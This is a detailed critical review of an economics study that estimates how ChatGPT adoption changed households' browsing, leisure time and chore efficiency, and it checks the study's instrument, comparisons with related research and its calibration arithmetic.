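The lack of diverging trends in 2022 also supports the study's interpretation, because if pupils leaving school were driving the result, some of the effect should have appeared that year too. But the trend could be too small to detect. A drift of 1.5% a year would explain the whole 3% difference in leisure growth between 2022 and 2024. The main estimate of that difference has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way. If the quarterly estimates for 2022 are similarly imprecise, a drift of 1.5% would look flat.

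The timing of the effect is more persuasive. Leisure browsing among exposed households rose mostly in 2024, when adoption picked up, with no noticeable rise in the first quarters after ChatGPT's release, when few people used it. If pupils finishing school in 2023 had caused the rise, it should have come earlier.

There is still reason for doubt here because many computers left the panel at about the same time. In the November version's adoption estimates, the number of computers falls from 131,283 for December 2023 to 47,383 for December 2024. The main regressions use only computers that stayed. If students tend to replace old laptops unless they still use them a lot for games and films, the highly exposed computers that remained in 2024 would show growing leisure simply because the others had gone. The paper does not show that this happened, but the authors could test it by checking whether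 exposure predicts which computers leave.

Exposure could also affect households through AI tools other than ChatGPT. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) points out that search engines have begun to put AI-generated summaries next to ordinary results. A household that looks up a lot of facts can benefit from these summaries without visiting ChatGPT. If this frees up time, the study's method attributes that time to the few extra ChatGPT adopters. The general conclusion that AI increased online leisure might still hold, but the estimated effect per ChatGPT adopter would be too large.

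The same thing happens if exposure leads existing users to use ChatGPT more, because the calculation counts only the extra adopters and attributes to them any additional leisure that heavier use produced among the rest. In the most exposed third of households, 20% had adopted ChatGPT by late 2024, and it took up 0.59% of all browsing time. In the least exposed third, the figures were 12% and 0.27%. If adopters and non-adopters browse for similar amounts of time, ChatGPT took up about 3.0% of an adopter's browsing in the first group and 2.3% in the second. Exposure therefore seems to be associated with heavier use as well as more adoption.

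These two problems would tend to exaggerate the effect per adopter, as would the adopters whom the tracking software misses. Even if leisure did increase, the true increase is probably well below a factor of 4.5.

### Which households the estimate describes

Even a perfect instrument would measure the effect only on households whose adoption depended on their exposure. The estimate would not reflect the effect on a programmer who would have tried ChatGPT whatever sites she visited in 2021, or on a retiree who would never have tried it.

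The adoption rates above give a rough idea of how many households the estimate describes. In the most exposed third, 20 of every 100 households were adopters. If that third were otherwise like the least exposed third, 12 of those 20 would have adopted even with low exposure, and the estimate would describe the other eight. The authors find a smaller influence of exposure after adding controls, 2.5 percentage points for a typical difference in exposure, so the true number is probably lower.

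ChatGPT was probably particularly useful to these households, since its usefulness is what led them to adopt it. Blank and colleagues give this as one reason why they find larger efficiency gains than workplace studies do. Multiplying the leisure effect by the number of ChatGPT users in the country would therefore be a mistake, since a typical user may have gained much less, and someone who tried ChatGPT once out of curiosity may have gained nothing.

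The method also assumes that higher exposure never makes a household less likely to adopt ChatGPT. That seems reasonable for most people, though a devoted Wikipedia reader who distrusts chatbots would be an exception.

### What changed between November and March

The program for the American Finance Association's *Special Session* (2026) on January 5 still included the claim that adopting ChatGPT reduces productive activity, which the authors dropped in March. The claim had limited support because the November version has a graph but no table of effects on productive browsing time, and the text accompanying the graph says only that productive browsing didn't increase as leisure browsing did.

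Blank and colleagues changed other parts of their method besides the base period for exposure. In November, they used monthly data and entered exposure as a plain share instead of a logarithm. In March, they compared 2024 with 2022 and added the controls for browsing habits. The table shows the November estimates for 2024 beside the March ones.

| Effect of adoption | November 2025 version | March 2026 version |
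|---|---|---|
| Log of all browsing time | −1.093 (not significant) | +1.243 |
| Log of leisure time | +2.090 | +1.512 |
| Leisure share | +30.0 points | +30.7 points |

The estimated rise in the leisure share is almost identical in the two versions, which is encouraging. The estimate for total browsing changed from a large but statistically insignificant fall to a large and significant rise. In the November version, the estimate for 2023 and 2024 together was a highly significant −2.661, which would mean that adopters cut their browsing by 93%, but the text describes the effect on total browsing as insignificant. Estimates for some types of site, including search engines, also changed sign.

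Another November estimate is that adoption reduced the share of browsing time spent on sites that ChatGPT could largely replace by 573 percentage points (a coefficient of −5.732). This suggests a more serious problem, because a share can't fall by more than 100 points. Sampling error doesn't explain the result, since even the smallest fall in the 95% interval is about 440 points.

The most likely explanation is that households were returning to their normal browsing. Some had spent an unusually large amount of time on these sites in the base period, perhaps because of an exam or a job search, and would have cut back afterward with or without ChatGPT. The method attributed that whole decline to a small number of additional adopters. Unrecorded adopters can't fully explain the result, because even if every adopter had stopped using these sites, the true increase in adoption would have to be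 more than four times the recorded increase. In the November design, exposure was therefore clearly linked to later browsing in some way other than through recorded adoption.

The March changes look like a sensible fix. Since exposure now comes from 2021 and the comparison starts with 2022, part of the return to normal should happen before the comparison begins. But the March tables leave out the estimate that gave the impossible result, so readers can't tell whether the fix worked. The leisure share may be stable because it is real, or because the problem persists, since a fall in the share of time spent on homework or job sites automatically raises the share of something else. Publishing the missing estimate would be an easy way to find out.

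### Outside scrutiny

There is little published criticism. The American Economic Association program lists four discussants for the session that included a paper by Schubert and his coauthors: Rachel Xiao, Yihao Yuan, Daniel Martin and Daniel Bjorkegren. It doesn't match them to papers or include their remarks. The American Finance Association's program lists no discussants.

A study by Brett Hollenbeck, H. Tai Lam, Anja Lambrecht and Nicolas Padilla, from the same economics session, comes closer to an independent check. They used browsing records from 2022 and 2023 to follow people after they adopted AI chatbots. According to the abstract in the American Economic Association program, they found no significant effect on visits to social media. Blank and colleagues also find little change in leisure before 2024, so the two studies don't conflict. An independent test of the leisure result would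 need to cover 2024 and ideally include the same people's phone use.

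## Which websites lost time and what ChatGPT was used for

If ChatGPT made online chores faster, adopters should have spent less of their browsing time on the kinds of site it can replace, and spent their extra leisure on sites where it is little help. Blank and colleagues look for this pattern by repeating their main estimate for each of Comscore's content categories and by examining which other sites people visited around the time they used ChatGPT.

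### Search and news down, games up

The table gives the estimated effect of adoption on each category's share of browsing time between 2022 and 2024, with intervals calculated as before.

| Category | Change in share, percentage points | Implied 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −17.7 | −33 to −2 |
| News | −3.9 | −6 to −1 |
| Shopping | −2.4 | −10 to +5 |
| Job search | −2.2 | −6 to +1 |
| Social media | +1.4 | −6 to +8 |
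| Information | +3.5 | 0 to +7 |
| Education | +5.3 | −3 to +13 |
| Entertainment | +8.0 | −3 to +19 |
| Games | +9.9 | +3 to +17 |
| Promotional | +24.2 | −8 to +57 |

Four more categories (technology, finances, communication and "other") also showed no significant change.

Blank and colleagues argue that the three significant results fit their explanation. Chatbots can replace much searching and news reading, but ChatGPT was not obviously useful for playing games in 2024, so the extra gaming probably reflects free time. This argument is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. With fourteen independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about half the time. Only the news result survives the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. Time on social media and entertainment, the online leisure most people would think of first,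 did not change detectably.

The sizes are also hard to believe. Google and Bing together took up 15.6% of browsing time in 2021, so a fall of 17.7 points would be more than the average household's total time on them. The households behind the estimate may search more than average, but the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

Changes in browsing shares should sum to zero, but the fourteen published changes sum to +27 points. The share of browsing outside these categories must therefore have fallen by about 27 points, a larger change than any in the table. The missing category may be multi-use sites, which appear in the study's chart of browsing around ChatGPT use but not in the table. The study does not discuss the largest published change, which is for promotional sites. That estimate is too imprecise to mean much, but few people visit promotional sites for fun, and it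 would be useful to know whether any of that time counts as leisure.

The education estimate offers some reassurance about the instrument. If pupils finishing school had caused the shift toward leisure, education sites should have lost a large share of browsing, but the interval rules out a fall of more than about three points. However, education sites are among those that ChatGPT can replace most fully, so the authors' explanation also predicts a fall.

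### What other browsing studies found

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, reach the same finding about search with a different method. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.) Their study is the one that found no effect on social media visits in 2022 and 2023, and it also uses Comscore records. From 74,940 active panel members, they select the 2,041 who used a chatbot in three consecutive weeks and compare those who had already started with those who started later. They count searches and page requests instead of minutes because people leave tabs open while doing something else.

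Adopters didn't search less at first, but from about 20 weeks after adoption they made 7.1 fewer searches a week, 21.7% below their earlier average of 32.7. Searches containing a question word fell by a third. The delay makes it more convincing that ChatGPT caused the drop. If another change, such as starting a new course, had led people to both adopt a chatbot and search less, their browsing would probably have changed straight away, while the habit of asking a chatbot instead of Google takes time to form.

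Both studies found that search fell, but their estimates differ greatly. Google and Bing took up 15.6% of browsing time, so a 21.7% fall would be about 3 percentage points rather than 18. The smaller figure is still inside Blank and colleagues' interval and seems more believable.

The two studies disagree more seriously about total browsing. Outside search, email, shopping and news, Padilla and colleagues find almost no change in page requests, with an interval from a fall of about 26% to a rise of about 25%. Blank and colleagues' central estimate is an increase by a factor of 3.5, and the bottom of their interval is a rise of about 30%. The studies cover different years and use different measures; a two-hour film, for example, may generate few page requests. Even so, a tripling of time online would be surprising if regular chatbot users in 2023 showed no sign of it.

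The studies also differ on education. Padilla and colleagues find that adopters made about 152 fewer weekly requests to education sites, compared with an earlier average of 170. For online learning platforms, the estimated fall of 124 is more than twice the earlier average of 56. A fall that large is possible only if visits would otherwise have grown a great deal, perhaps with the start of a school year, so its size is doubtful. Sites outside the 500 most visited lost 26% of their requests, while the largest sites lost none. Such a shift would not show up in Blank and colleagues' broad categories.

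Padilla and colleagues assume that chatbots don't affect news, email and shopping, and use these activities to control for how active each person is online. That assumption seems to contradict the fall in news reading, but their test of it is weak. The estimated change in the three categories together is −778 requests a week, which is larger than the earlier average of 649 but not statistically significant. News accounted for only a tenth of those requests, so it could have fallen sharply without the test detecting it.

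*The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) compares daily visits to 30 newspaper sites with visits to the 100 largest shopping sites, using estimates from the web analytics company SimilarWeb. Newspaper traffic fell by 13.2% relative to shopping traffic after August 2024, but did not clearly fall on this measure after two earlier breaks in 2023. The timing fits the growth in ChatGPT use during 2024.

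It is less clear that chatbots caused the fall. SimilarWeb's figures don't show who used ChatGPT, and the six months after August include the holiday season, when shopping sites are busy. Zhao and Berman also used Comscore data to separate visits through Google from direct visits. Most of the drop was in direct visits, so a change in Google's rankings or AI summaries in its search results can't easily explain it. Some readers may have started asking ChatGPT about the news instead of opening a newspaper's front page. But Comscore's panel members also changed their overall browsing in a similar way during 2024, and Zhao and Berman call their evidence on the cause only suggestive.

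### The half hour around a ChatGPT visit

Comscore records that someone opened ChatGPT, but not what they typed, so Blank and colleagues try to infer the purpose from the other sites visited around the same time. A question about a financial formula could come from a student revising for an exam, an analyst preparing a presentation or a person choosing an investment. If the person also visited a university's course site in the same half hour, the best guess is that they were a student revising.

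The 2026 study divides browsing from 2022 to 2024 into about 3.6 million half-hour intervals and marks those that include a visit to ChatGPT's or OpenAI's site. These made up 0.2% of intervals in 2023 and 1.1% in 2024. If the intervals are spread evenly over the three years, roughly 16,000 included such a visit, most of them in 2024. The study compares these intervals with browsing by households that never used ChatGPT, matched on age group, income group, day of the week and time of day. For example, it compares a young, high-income household using ChatGPT on a Tuesday evening with young, high-income households that never used it and were browsing on Tuesday evenings.

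| Type of site | Share of time around ChatGPT use | Difference from matched non-users, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | 80.1% | +25.2 |
| Mixed | 9.5% | not given in the text |
| Leisure | 7.6% | −13.7 |
| Advertising and content delivery | 1.2% | not given in the text |

The matched non-users spent about 55% of their time on productive sites and 21% on leisure sites. ChatGPT users also did somewhat more productive browsing before ChatGPT existed and on the days they used it, but those differences were much smaller. This is good evidence that people tended to open ChatGPT while doing something productive, but it doesn't show that they finished sooner.

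Google accounts for much of the 25-point gap in productive browsing. Its share of browsing time was 16 points higher around ChatGPT use than among non-users, and the study counts all of that time as productive, even searches for fun. If it counted Google as mixed, the gap would shrink to about 9 points.

The high Google use is consistent with ChatGPT replacing searches if adopters search less overall but still use both tools when they have a problem to solve. Some people also reach ChatGPT by searching for it, and Google Docs and Gmail have google.com addresses, so a student who writes an essay in Google Docs may appear to be searching. Gholami and colleagues, who also use Comscore data, ask whether chatbots displace ordinary web navigation or restructure it. The half-hour intervals suggest at least some restructuring.

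Of the 30 sites with the largest increases around ChatGPT use, 16 are for courses, textbooks or exams. They include Quizlet, Pearson, Blackboard, Chegg and Instructure, which has the largest increase of the 16, at 4.7 points. Together these 16 sites account for about 9 points, while the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn add less than one. The list also includes the design tool Canva and two writing aids, QuillBot and Grammarly. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, and Character.ai, where people talk to invented characters, have more to do with leisure.

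Hardly anything on the list relates to typical online chores such as paying bills or searching for flights. Amazon and eBay were less common around ChatGPT use than in ordinary browsing. On home computers in 2023 and 2024, people seem to have used ChatGPT mainly for studying and writing. These browsing patterns provide no evidence that it made shopping or household paperwork faster.

### What the surrounding sites can't reveal

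Blank and colleagues acknowledge that people may finish a task entirely inside ChatGPT, leaving no trace on other sites, or may do several unrelated things at once. The researchers regard both as noise that could affect the size of their results but not the overall pattern.

The first weakness could also overstate the share of ChatGPT use that is schoolwork, because the method will tend to pick up tasks that need a second website, as homework often does, and miss advice, recipes and conversation. A father who asks ChatGPT what to cook with leftover rice may need no other website, so his visit adds little or nothing to the surrounding browsing. If his daughter uses ChatGPT with her assignment open in another tab, her visit adds half an hour of productive time.

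Chat logs contain people's questions but not the rest of their browsing. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in mid-2024, during Blank and colleagues' study period, to over 70% by mid-2025. Tutoring made up about 10% of messages. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports from the same research that nearly half of messages asked for information and 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something. Only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection.

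The trend toward personal use has continued. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline in work-related messages on consumer accounts from July 2024 to December 2025, and OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) says the balance between work and personal use followed past trends in early 2026. OpenAI's most recent release, *Signals individual data* (2026), extends to September 2026 but leaves out company accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so it probably understates use for work.

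These figures don't confirm that home use is 80% productive, because "non-work" includes both homework and bedtime stories. Some of the 80% may also be paid work rather than unpaid work at home. In mid-2024, almost half of the messages on consumer accounts were about work, and some of those users were presumably doing paid work on their own computers, which counts as productive browsing too. Consistent with this, the 30 sites that stood out include Microsoft's SharePoint and the programming site GitHub.

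Anthropic's logs give more detail on personal use, though Claude has unusually many programmers among its users. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), about 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Personal conversations most often produced explanations (25%) or recommendations (22%), and only 6% produced a document. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and tax questions surged before the April filing deadline. People also used Claude for fan fiction, poetry and emotional support. Cooking and taxes are home production, while reading or writing fan fiction is leisure. The browsing method would miss much of both.

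Coursework was a smaller part of Claude's use than one might expect from the list of websites. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), it fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Neither chatbot's logs cover the same people as the browsing study, or its whole period. But tutoring made up a tenth of ChatGPT messages, so the surrounding sites probably exaggerate the role of schoolwork.

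The logs also help explain why search would lose time first. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. At home they more often want an answer, which they used to get from a search engine.

### Faster homework and lower exam scores

Efficiency is harder to measure for schoolwork than for a task like searching for flights, because a pupil who finishes an assignment in half the time may not have learned what it was meant to teach.

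*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. A digital platform recorded how long the pupils spent on homework and what marks they got. In a June 2025 survey, about 80% of the pupils said they had used generative AI, and they reported when they had first done so. The paper compares changes in each adopter's results with changes among pupils who never adopted it.

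About six months after adoption, an average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, and homework marks were 18% higher. Marks per minute had therefore risen by about 68% (1.18 × 64 ÷ 45 ≈ 1.68), so the homework records alone would suggest a large productivity gain. But scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24% lower in the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower in the college entrance exam.

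How pupils used AI seems to matter a great deal. After more than five months of use, 81% of adopters finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than even the quickest pupils who didn't use AI. They got high homework marks but poor exam results, which suggests that AI was doing their homework. Adopters who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. Strömberg and colleagues caution that this last comparison isn't causal, since the pupils who kept working may have had stricter parents or known better how to study with AI.

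The homework time saved was only 5% to 6% of the pupils' weekly study time, and it is hard to see how that alone could lower their exam marks by a fifth. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils also gave AI smaller tasks and then learned less from lessons. Another possibility is that some pupils lost interest in school and took up AI at the same time. The authors reply that a 20% fall within six months was extremely rare without AI, occurring for only five non-users. Marks also fell more among heavier users, by 30% for those who reported five or more hours of use a week and 5% for those who reported less than one.

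Experiments support the direction of the result, at least for tools that simply give answers. Strömberg and colleagues cite a randomized trial of about 1,000 Turkish high-school students, in which such a tool improved practice results but lowered scores on a closed-book maths test by 17%. They also cite a Harvard trial in which physics students learned more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* draws a similar contrast and warns that the effects of uncontrolled use could far outweigh the gains from the bank's own controlled projects.

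The Chinese percentages may not carry over to American households, where the tools, exams and teaching differ. Some of the people on course sites in Blank and colleagues' data were also adults, who may have had stronger reasons to learn the material. But the same measurement problem applies, because a family's browsing records could look the same whether a girl copies ChatGPT's answers or asks it to explain fractions and then does the exercises herself. In the second case, her parent has saved half an hour without her learning any less.

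## How the 76% to 176% efficiency figure is derived

The browsing records show how long households spent on websites, but not whether they finished their tasks or how well. A family that plans a whole holiday in half an hour looks the same in the data as one that gives up after half an hour. Blank and colleagues therefore infer how much more efficient ChatGPT made people at online chores from how adopters divided their time, which requires a model of how people choose between chores and leisure.

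Aguiar, Bils and colleagues built the original model in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2021) to find out whether better video games had led young American men to work less. They faced a similar problem, because time diaries record how long someone plays but not how good the game is.

### Choosing between chores and leisure

In the adapted model, a household spends an amount of time z on productive browsing and ℓ on leisure browsing, and chooses the split that gives it the most satisfaction. Satisfaction, v, is the sum of a leisure term and a productive term:

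v = (θ_ℓ ξ_ℓ ℓ)^(1 − 1/η_ℓ) ÷ (1 − 1/η_ℓ) + (θ_z ξ_z z)^(1 − 1/η_z) ÷ (1 − 1/η_z)

Here ξ (xi) is efficiency, meaning how much an hour of the activity yields, θ (theta) is the household's taste for the activity, and η (eta) determines how quickly extra time loses its value. When η is low, extra time loses value quickly, as when another hour on the bank's website is worth very little once the bills are paid. When η is high, as it might be for a long television series, the tenth hour is nearly as welcome as the first.

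In the best split, one more minute is worth the same in either activity. If ω (omega) is that value, then

ln z = (η_z − 1) × ln(θ_z ξ_z) − η_z × ln ω

and the same formula, with its own parameters, gives leisure time.

Adopting ChatGPT multiplies ξ_z by the efficiency factor, 1 + δ. Greater efficiency makes a minute of chores more rewarding, but the household also needs fewer minutes. If η_z is below 1, the second effect is stronger and chore time falls.

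Chore time doesn't fall by much, however, unless η_z is far below 1. Suppose η_z is 0.84, close to the value behind the headline range, and ChatGPT doubles efficiency while ω stays the same. An hour of chores shrinks to about 54 minutes, and the household gets 79% more done. Households in this model take most of an efficiency gain as extra output, so even a modest fall in chore time implies a large gain in efficiency.

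### Elasticities from rainfall

To use the model, Blank and colleagues need to know how people divide extra time online when nothing else has changed. They estimate this from rain, which keeps people indoors and at their computers. They group households by age, income and region, and relate each group's quarterly browsing to rainfall in its region.

The results are Engel elasticities, which give the percentage change in time spent on an activity when total time online rises by 1%. The intervals in the table come from the t-statistics, as before.

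| Type of browsing | Elasticity without the rainfall instrument | Elasticity with it | Implied 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | 0.991 | 0.931 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Mixed | 1.026 | 1.110 | 0.99 to 1.23 |
| Leisure | 1.130 | 1.374 | 1.20 to 1.54 |

If a wet quarter adds 10% to total time online, productive browsing rises by about 9% and leisure browsing by about 14%. Productive browsing therefore just qualifies as a time necessity, while leisure browsing is a time luxury.

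In the model, each elasticity equals the activity's own η divided by η̄ (eta-bar), the average across activities. The rainfall estimates therefore give the ratio of η_z to η_ℓ, which is 0.678, but not the size of either. The authors have to choose η̄ on other grounds, and the result depends heavily on their choice.

Rain is a popular but often criticized instrument. It is valid here only if it affects the mix of browsing solely by changing total time online, but it changes many other things too. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and counted 194 potential violations of this kind of assumption in research that uses weather as an instrument.

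The rainfall estimates could exaggerate how much of any spare hour goes to leisure, because rain mostly stops people from doing enjoyable things outdoors. A boy whose football match is canceled may play a football game online because he wanted to play football, not because he has a spare hour, while his father's need to pay the electricity bill hasn't changed.

The regressions also have few controls. They adjust for age, income group and quarter, but the results table lists no control for region. Much of the comparison may therefore be between places with wet climates, such as Seattle, and places with dry ones, such as Phoenix, which differ in much more than weather. The weather data end in 2023, so the elasticities don't cover the year in which most of the leisure effect appeared.

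These problems don't necessarily inflate the headline figure. The calculation below would give a top figure of about 272% instead of 176% with the elasticities estimated without rainfall, and about 220% with an alternative set from the paper's appendix, based on shares of time. Extrapolation is a greater worry, because a rainy quarter changes time online only modestly, while the authors apply the same elasticities to a household whose leisure browsing has supposedly grown 4.5-fold.

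### The calculation behind 176%

The top of the range takes four steps and assumes that ChatGPT has no effect on the efficiency of leisure browsing.

1. The study's main estimate of the effect of adoption on leisure browsing is +1.512 in logs, a factor of about 4.5.
2. Productive browsing normally grows 0.678 times as fast as leisure browsing in logs (0.931 ÷ 1.374). It should therefore have risen by 0.678 × 1.512 ≈ 1.025, a factor of about 2.8.
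3. It actually rose by 0.011, or about 1%. The shortfall is 1.025 − 0.011 = 1.014.
4. Converted from logs, the shortfall is exp(1.014) − 1 ≈ 1.76, or 176%.

For a household that used to spend an hour on productive sites, the elasticities predict 167 minutes after adoption, but the estimated time is 61 minutes. The predicted time is 2.76 times the estimate, or 176% more. Blank and colleagues attribute the whole difference to ChatGPT making chores more efficient.

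The formula gives −24%, a loss in efficiency, if we use the growth rates from the simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters, in which productive browsing grew faster than leisure browsing. The 176% figure therefore depends on the exposure instrument being valid, as well as on the model.

### How the lower figure arises

The authors say it is probably too strong to assume that leisure browsing gains nothing from ChatGPT. They therefore introduce ψ (psi), the gain in leisure efficiency as a fraction of the gain in productive efficiency. If ψ is 0.5, for example, a doubling of productive efficiency comes with a 50% gain in leisure efficiency. The equation becomes

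(1 − η_z) × ln(1 + δ) + 0.678 × (η_ℓ − 1) × ln(1 + ψδ) = 1.014

When η_ℓ is above 1, people spend more time on leisure as it improves. Part of the growth in leisure browsing then comes from improvements in leisure itself, so faster chores account for less of it.

To choose ψ, the authors compare the average share of activities that ChatGPT could replace on leisure sites (17.7%) and productive sites (50.7%). They give the ratio as 0.117 ÷ 0.507 ≈ 0.23, but 0.117 is evidently a mistake for 0.177, and the correct ratio is 0.35. They use the wrong ratio to pick values of ψ near 0.23 and about twice as high, and they also consider 0 and 1.

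They consider values of η̄ from 0.73 to 1.07. Below 0.73, leisure browsing would have an η under 1, which they regard as implausible. Above 1.07, productive browsing would have an η over 1, and the shortfall in productive time would imply a loss of efficiency. They rule out such a loss partly because productive time didn't grow when total time did. This is somewhat circular, because the calculation is supposed to explain that fact. The table gives all their results.

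| η̄ | ψ = 0 | ψ = 0.25 | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 175.5% | 174.5% | 174.1% | 173.8% |
| 0.90 | 175.5% | 85.2% | 75.6% | 66.5% |
| 1.00 | 175.5% | 33.6% | 28.8% | 24.2% |
| 1.07 | 175.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The authors prefer the row for 0.90, which they call "a pragmatic choice," because it is midway between their limits. Within that row, they use values of ψ from 0 to 0.5, because 0.5 is about twice their estimated ratio. This gives the published range of 76% to 176%.

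The low end of the range depends on which row is used. With the same values of ψ, the range would be 174% to 176% in the top row and 1.5% to 176% in the bottom one. Correcting the slip would change the low end much less, from 76% to about 71%, because twice the correct ratio is about 0.70.

The high end is the same in every row, but it requires ψ to be exactly zero. If ψ were only 0.01, the figure in the preferred row would fall from 176% to about 133%. Oddly, the top of the preferred range depends on an assumption that the authors consider too strong.

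### Scaled gain and efficiency factor

The percentages in the table are scaled efficiency gains. The quantity that Blank and colleagues report is

(1 + δ)^(1 − η_z) − 1

whereas the increase in efficiency is δ itself. The two would be equal if η_z were zero. In the preferred row, η_z is 0.931 × 0.90 ≈ 0.838, so the exponent is only 0.162. Raising a large number to such a small power makes it look much smaller.

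The paper's calibration section labels the quantity as scaled, but the introduction just refers to "efficiency gains" and says that efficiency roughly doubles. The paper doesn't report the efficiency factors, so the next table gives them, calculated here from the paper's equation and parameters.

| η̄ | ψ = 0 | ψ = 0.25 | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 0.90 | 519 | 45 | 32 | 23 |
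| 1.00 | 2.4 million | 67 | 39 | 23 |
| 1.07 | more than 100 digits | 88 | 45 | 23 |

At the top of the published range, 2.755 raised to the power 1/0.1621 is about 519. At the bottom, 1.756 raised to the same power is about 32.

Someone who is 76% more efficient in the ordinary sense does an hour's chores in 34 minutes, and someone who is 176% more efficient does them in 22. If the model and its inputs are right, adopters could do them in less than two minutes for the 76% figure and in seven seconds for the 176% figure. The headline figures therefore don't match the efficiency gains the model implies, and those implied gains aren't believable.

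Even the smallest factor in the table, 23, is implausibly large as an average over all productive browsing. In one of the paper's most favorable examples, ChatGPT cuts 20 to 30 minutes of searching about a leaking faucet to less than two minutes. That is a factor of roughly 10 to 15 for a task well suited to a chatbot. Productive browsing also includes tasks that ChatGPT could only partly do in 2024, such as ordering from Amazon and handing in homework through school software.

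The study's exposure scores suggest a rough ceiling of about 2 for the efficiency factor. If ChatGPT could replace 50.7% of what people do on productive sites, and did it instantly, the other 49.3% would still take as long as before, so the household could finish the same tasks in about half the time. People could exceed that ceiling by doing more of the tasks that ChatGPT speeds up, but reaching 32 this way is hard to imagine.

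At the lower end, with ψ at 0.5 and δ at about 31, leisure browsing also becomes about 17 times as efficient. This is another strange result, because an hour of games or social media would have to provide what 17 hours did before. In Augmented Returns, Schubert writes that the estimates also imply smaller efficiency gains for leisure, but the study doesn't measure these gains, which come from the assumed value of ψ.

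In the calibration table, a smaller percentage can correspond to a larger gain in efficiency. In the column where ψ is 0.25, the scaled gain falls from 174% at the top to less than 2% at the bottom, while the efficiency factor rises from 23 to 88.

When ψ is zero, 176% would be close to the true gain if η_z were close to zero. That could be the case if most households have a fixed list of chores, since a family with four bills doesn't start paying seven because paying bills has become easier. But given the rainfall estimates, η_ℓ would then be close to zero as well, and people would soon have enough leisure too. The authors rule this out by setting the lower limit for η̄ at 0.73, so they can't also read the scaled gain as an ordinary percentage.

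Aguiar and colleagues use their version of the scaled measure more carefully. Between 2004–07 and 2014–17, men aged 21 to 30 increased their recreational computer time by 60%. The elasticities predicted a rise of 22%, based on how much more time these men spent on eating, sleeping and personal care. The remaining 38 percentage points are the scaled measure, which they describe mainly as the part of the increase that better technology explains. They undo the scaling before calculating how this technology changed the value of leisure.

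The distinction also matters less in their case. They estimated from the falling prices of computers and games that the technology improved by 3.6% a year, compared with a scaled figure of 2.9%. They used these two numbers to derive the η̄ of 0.73 that Blank and colleagues borrow. They call that value "a rough guide rather than a firm estimate," and it describes leisure in general, including sleep and television, rather than time online.

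The 176% figure would be better described as a shortfall in time. Adopters spent about 64% less time (1 − 1/2.76) on productive sites than the growth in their leisure browsing would predict. Faster chores could cause this shortfall, but so could other changes.

### Where the extra leisure came from

Stanford's article says that ChatGPT users had more free time because they did productive tasks more efficiently. That would make sense if they had spent less time on productive sites, but in the earlier example of 100 minutes of browsing, none of the extra leisure time came from those sites.

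Schubert explained in an email quoted by UCLA Anderson Review that "overall time spent online becomes more attractive" after adoption. People who spend more time online would normally use at least some of the extra time for productive tasks. Since they didn't, he argues, they must be getting those tasks done faster.

We can test this argument on the same example, in which total browsing grows to 158 minutes. The table compares the study's estimates with predictions based on the rainfall elasticities for the same growth.

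| Type of browsing | Minutes before | Predicted after | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | 55 | 84 | 56 |
| Mixed | 27 | 45 | 20 |
| Leisure | 18 | 34 | 82 |

The predictions add up to slightly more than 158 because the three elasticities aren't exactly consistent with each other. Schubert is right that productive browsing falls short of its prediction, by 28 minutes. But leisure exceeds its prediction by 48 minutes, so the extra time online can't explain the growth in leisure either. Something else must have made leisure browsing more attractive, or the leisure estimate is too high.

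The basic model also holds total time online fixed, so leisure can grow only if productive browsing shrinks. The study relaxes this assumption when applying the model to the data, but it doesn't model why total time rises.

In Aguiar and colleagues' baseline model, an improvement in one activity increases the total time spent on the whole group of activities only if that activity's η is above 1. Leisure browsing meets this condition in the preferred row, but productive browsing doesn't. Faster chores alone should therefore reduce total time online. A large rise in that total would suggest better online leisure, or time saved somewhere the records don't cover.

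There is a serious possibility that ChatGPT saves time on offline chores. It might shorten a phone call to an insurer, or help a parent plan the week's meals and make fewer trips to the shop, and the family could then use the saved time on a streaming site. This would be a gain in home production, and workplace evidence gives some support to the idea that people use AI to gain leisure. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, find that workers take their time savings mainly as leisure on the job. But the 76% to 176% figure describes efficiency at online chores, and we could infer little about that from a gain in offline ones.

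Phones could also create a shortfall in productive browsing. If a woman starts asking ChatGPT about recipes and tax rules on her phone, her search time on the computer falls, but the minutes on her phone don't appear in the records. She may be faster, but the calculation treats her new method as if it took no time. The same happens if she moves her shopping or banking to an app. This would distort the result if households with higher exposure moved more of their chores to phones than households with lower exposure did, but a general shift that affected both alike would not.

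Data on time use cannot distinguish changes in taste or need from changes in efficiency, because taste and efficiency always appear multiplied together in the equations. Aguiar and colleagues state that they count a general shift in preferences as a change in technology. In the household study, a pupil leaving school would count as a gain in efficiency if the exposure instrument failed to remove the effect. So would someone accepting ChatGPT's first answer where they would once have compared five websites, even if the answer is worse.

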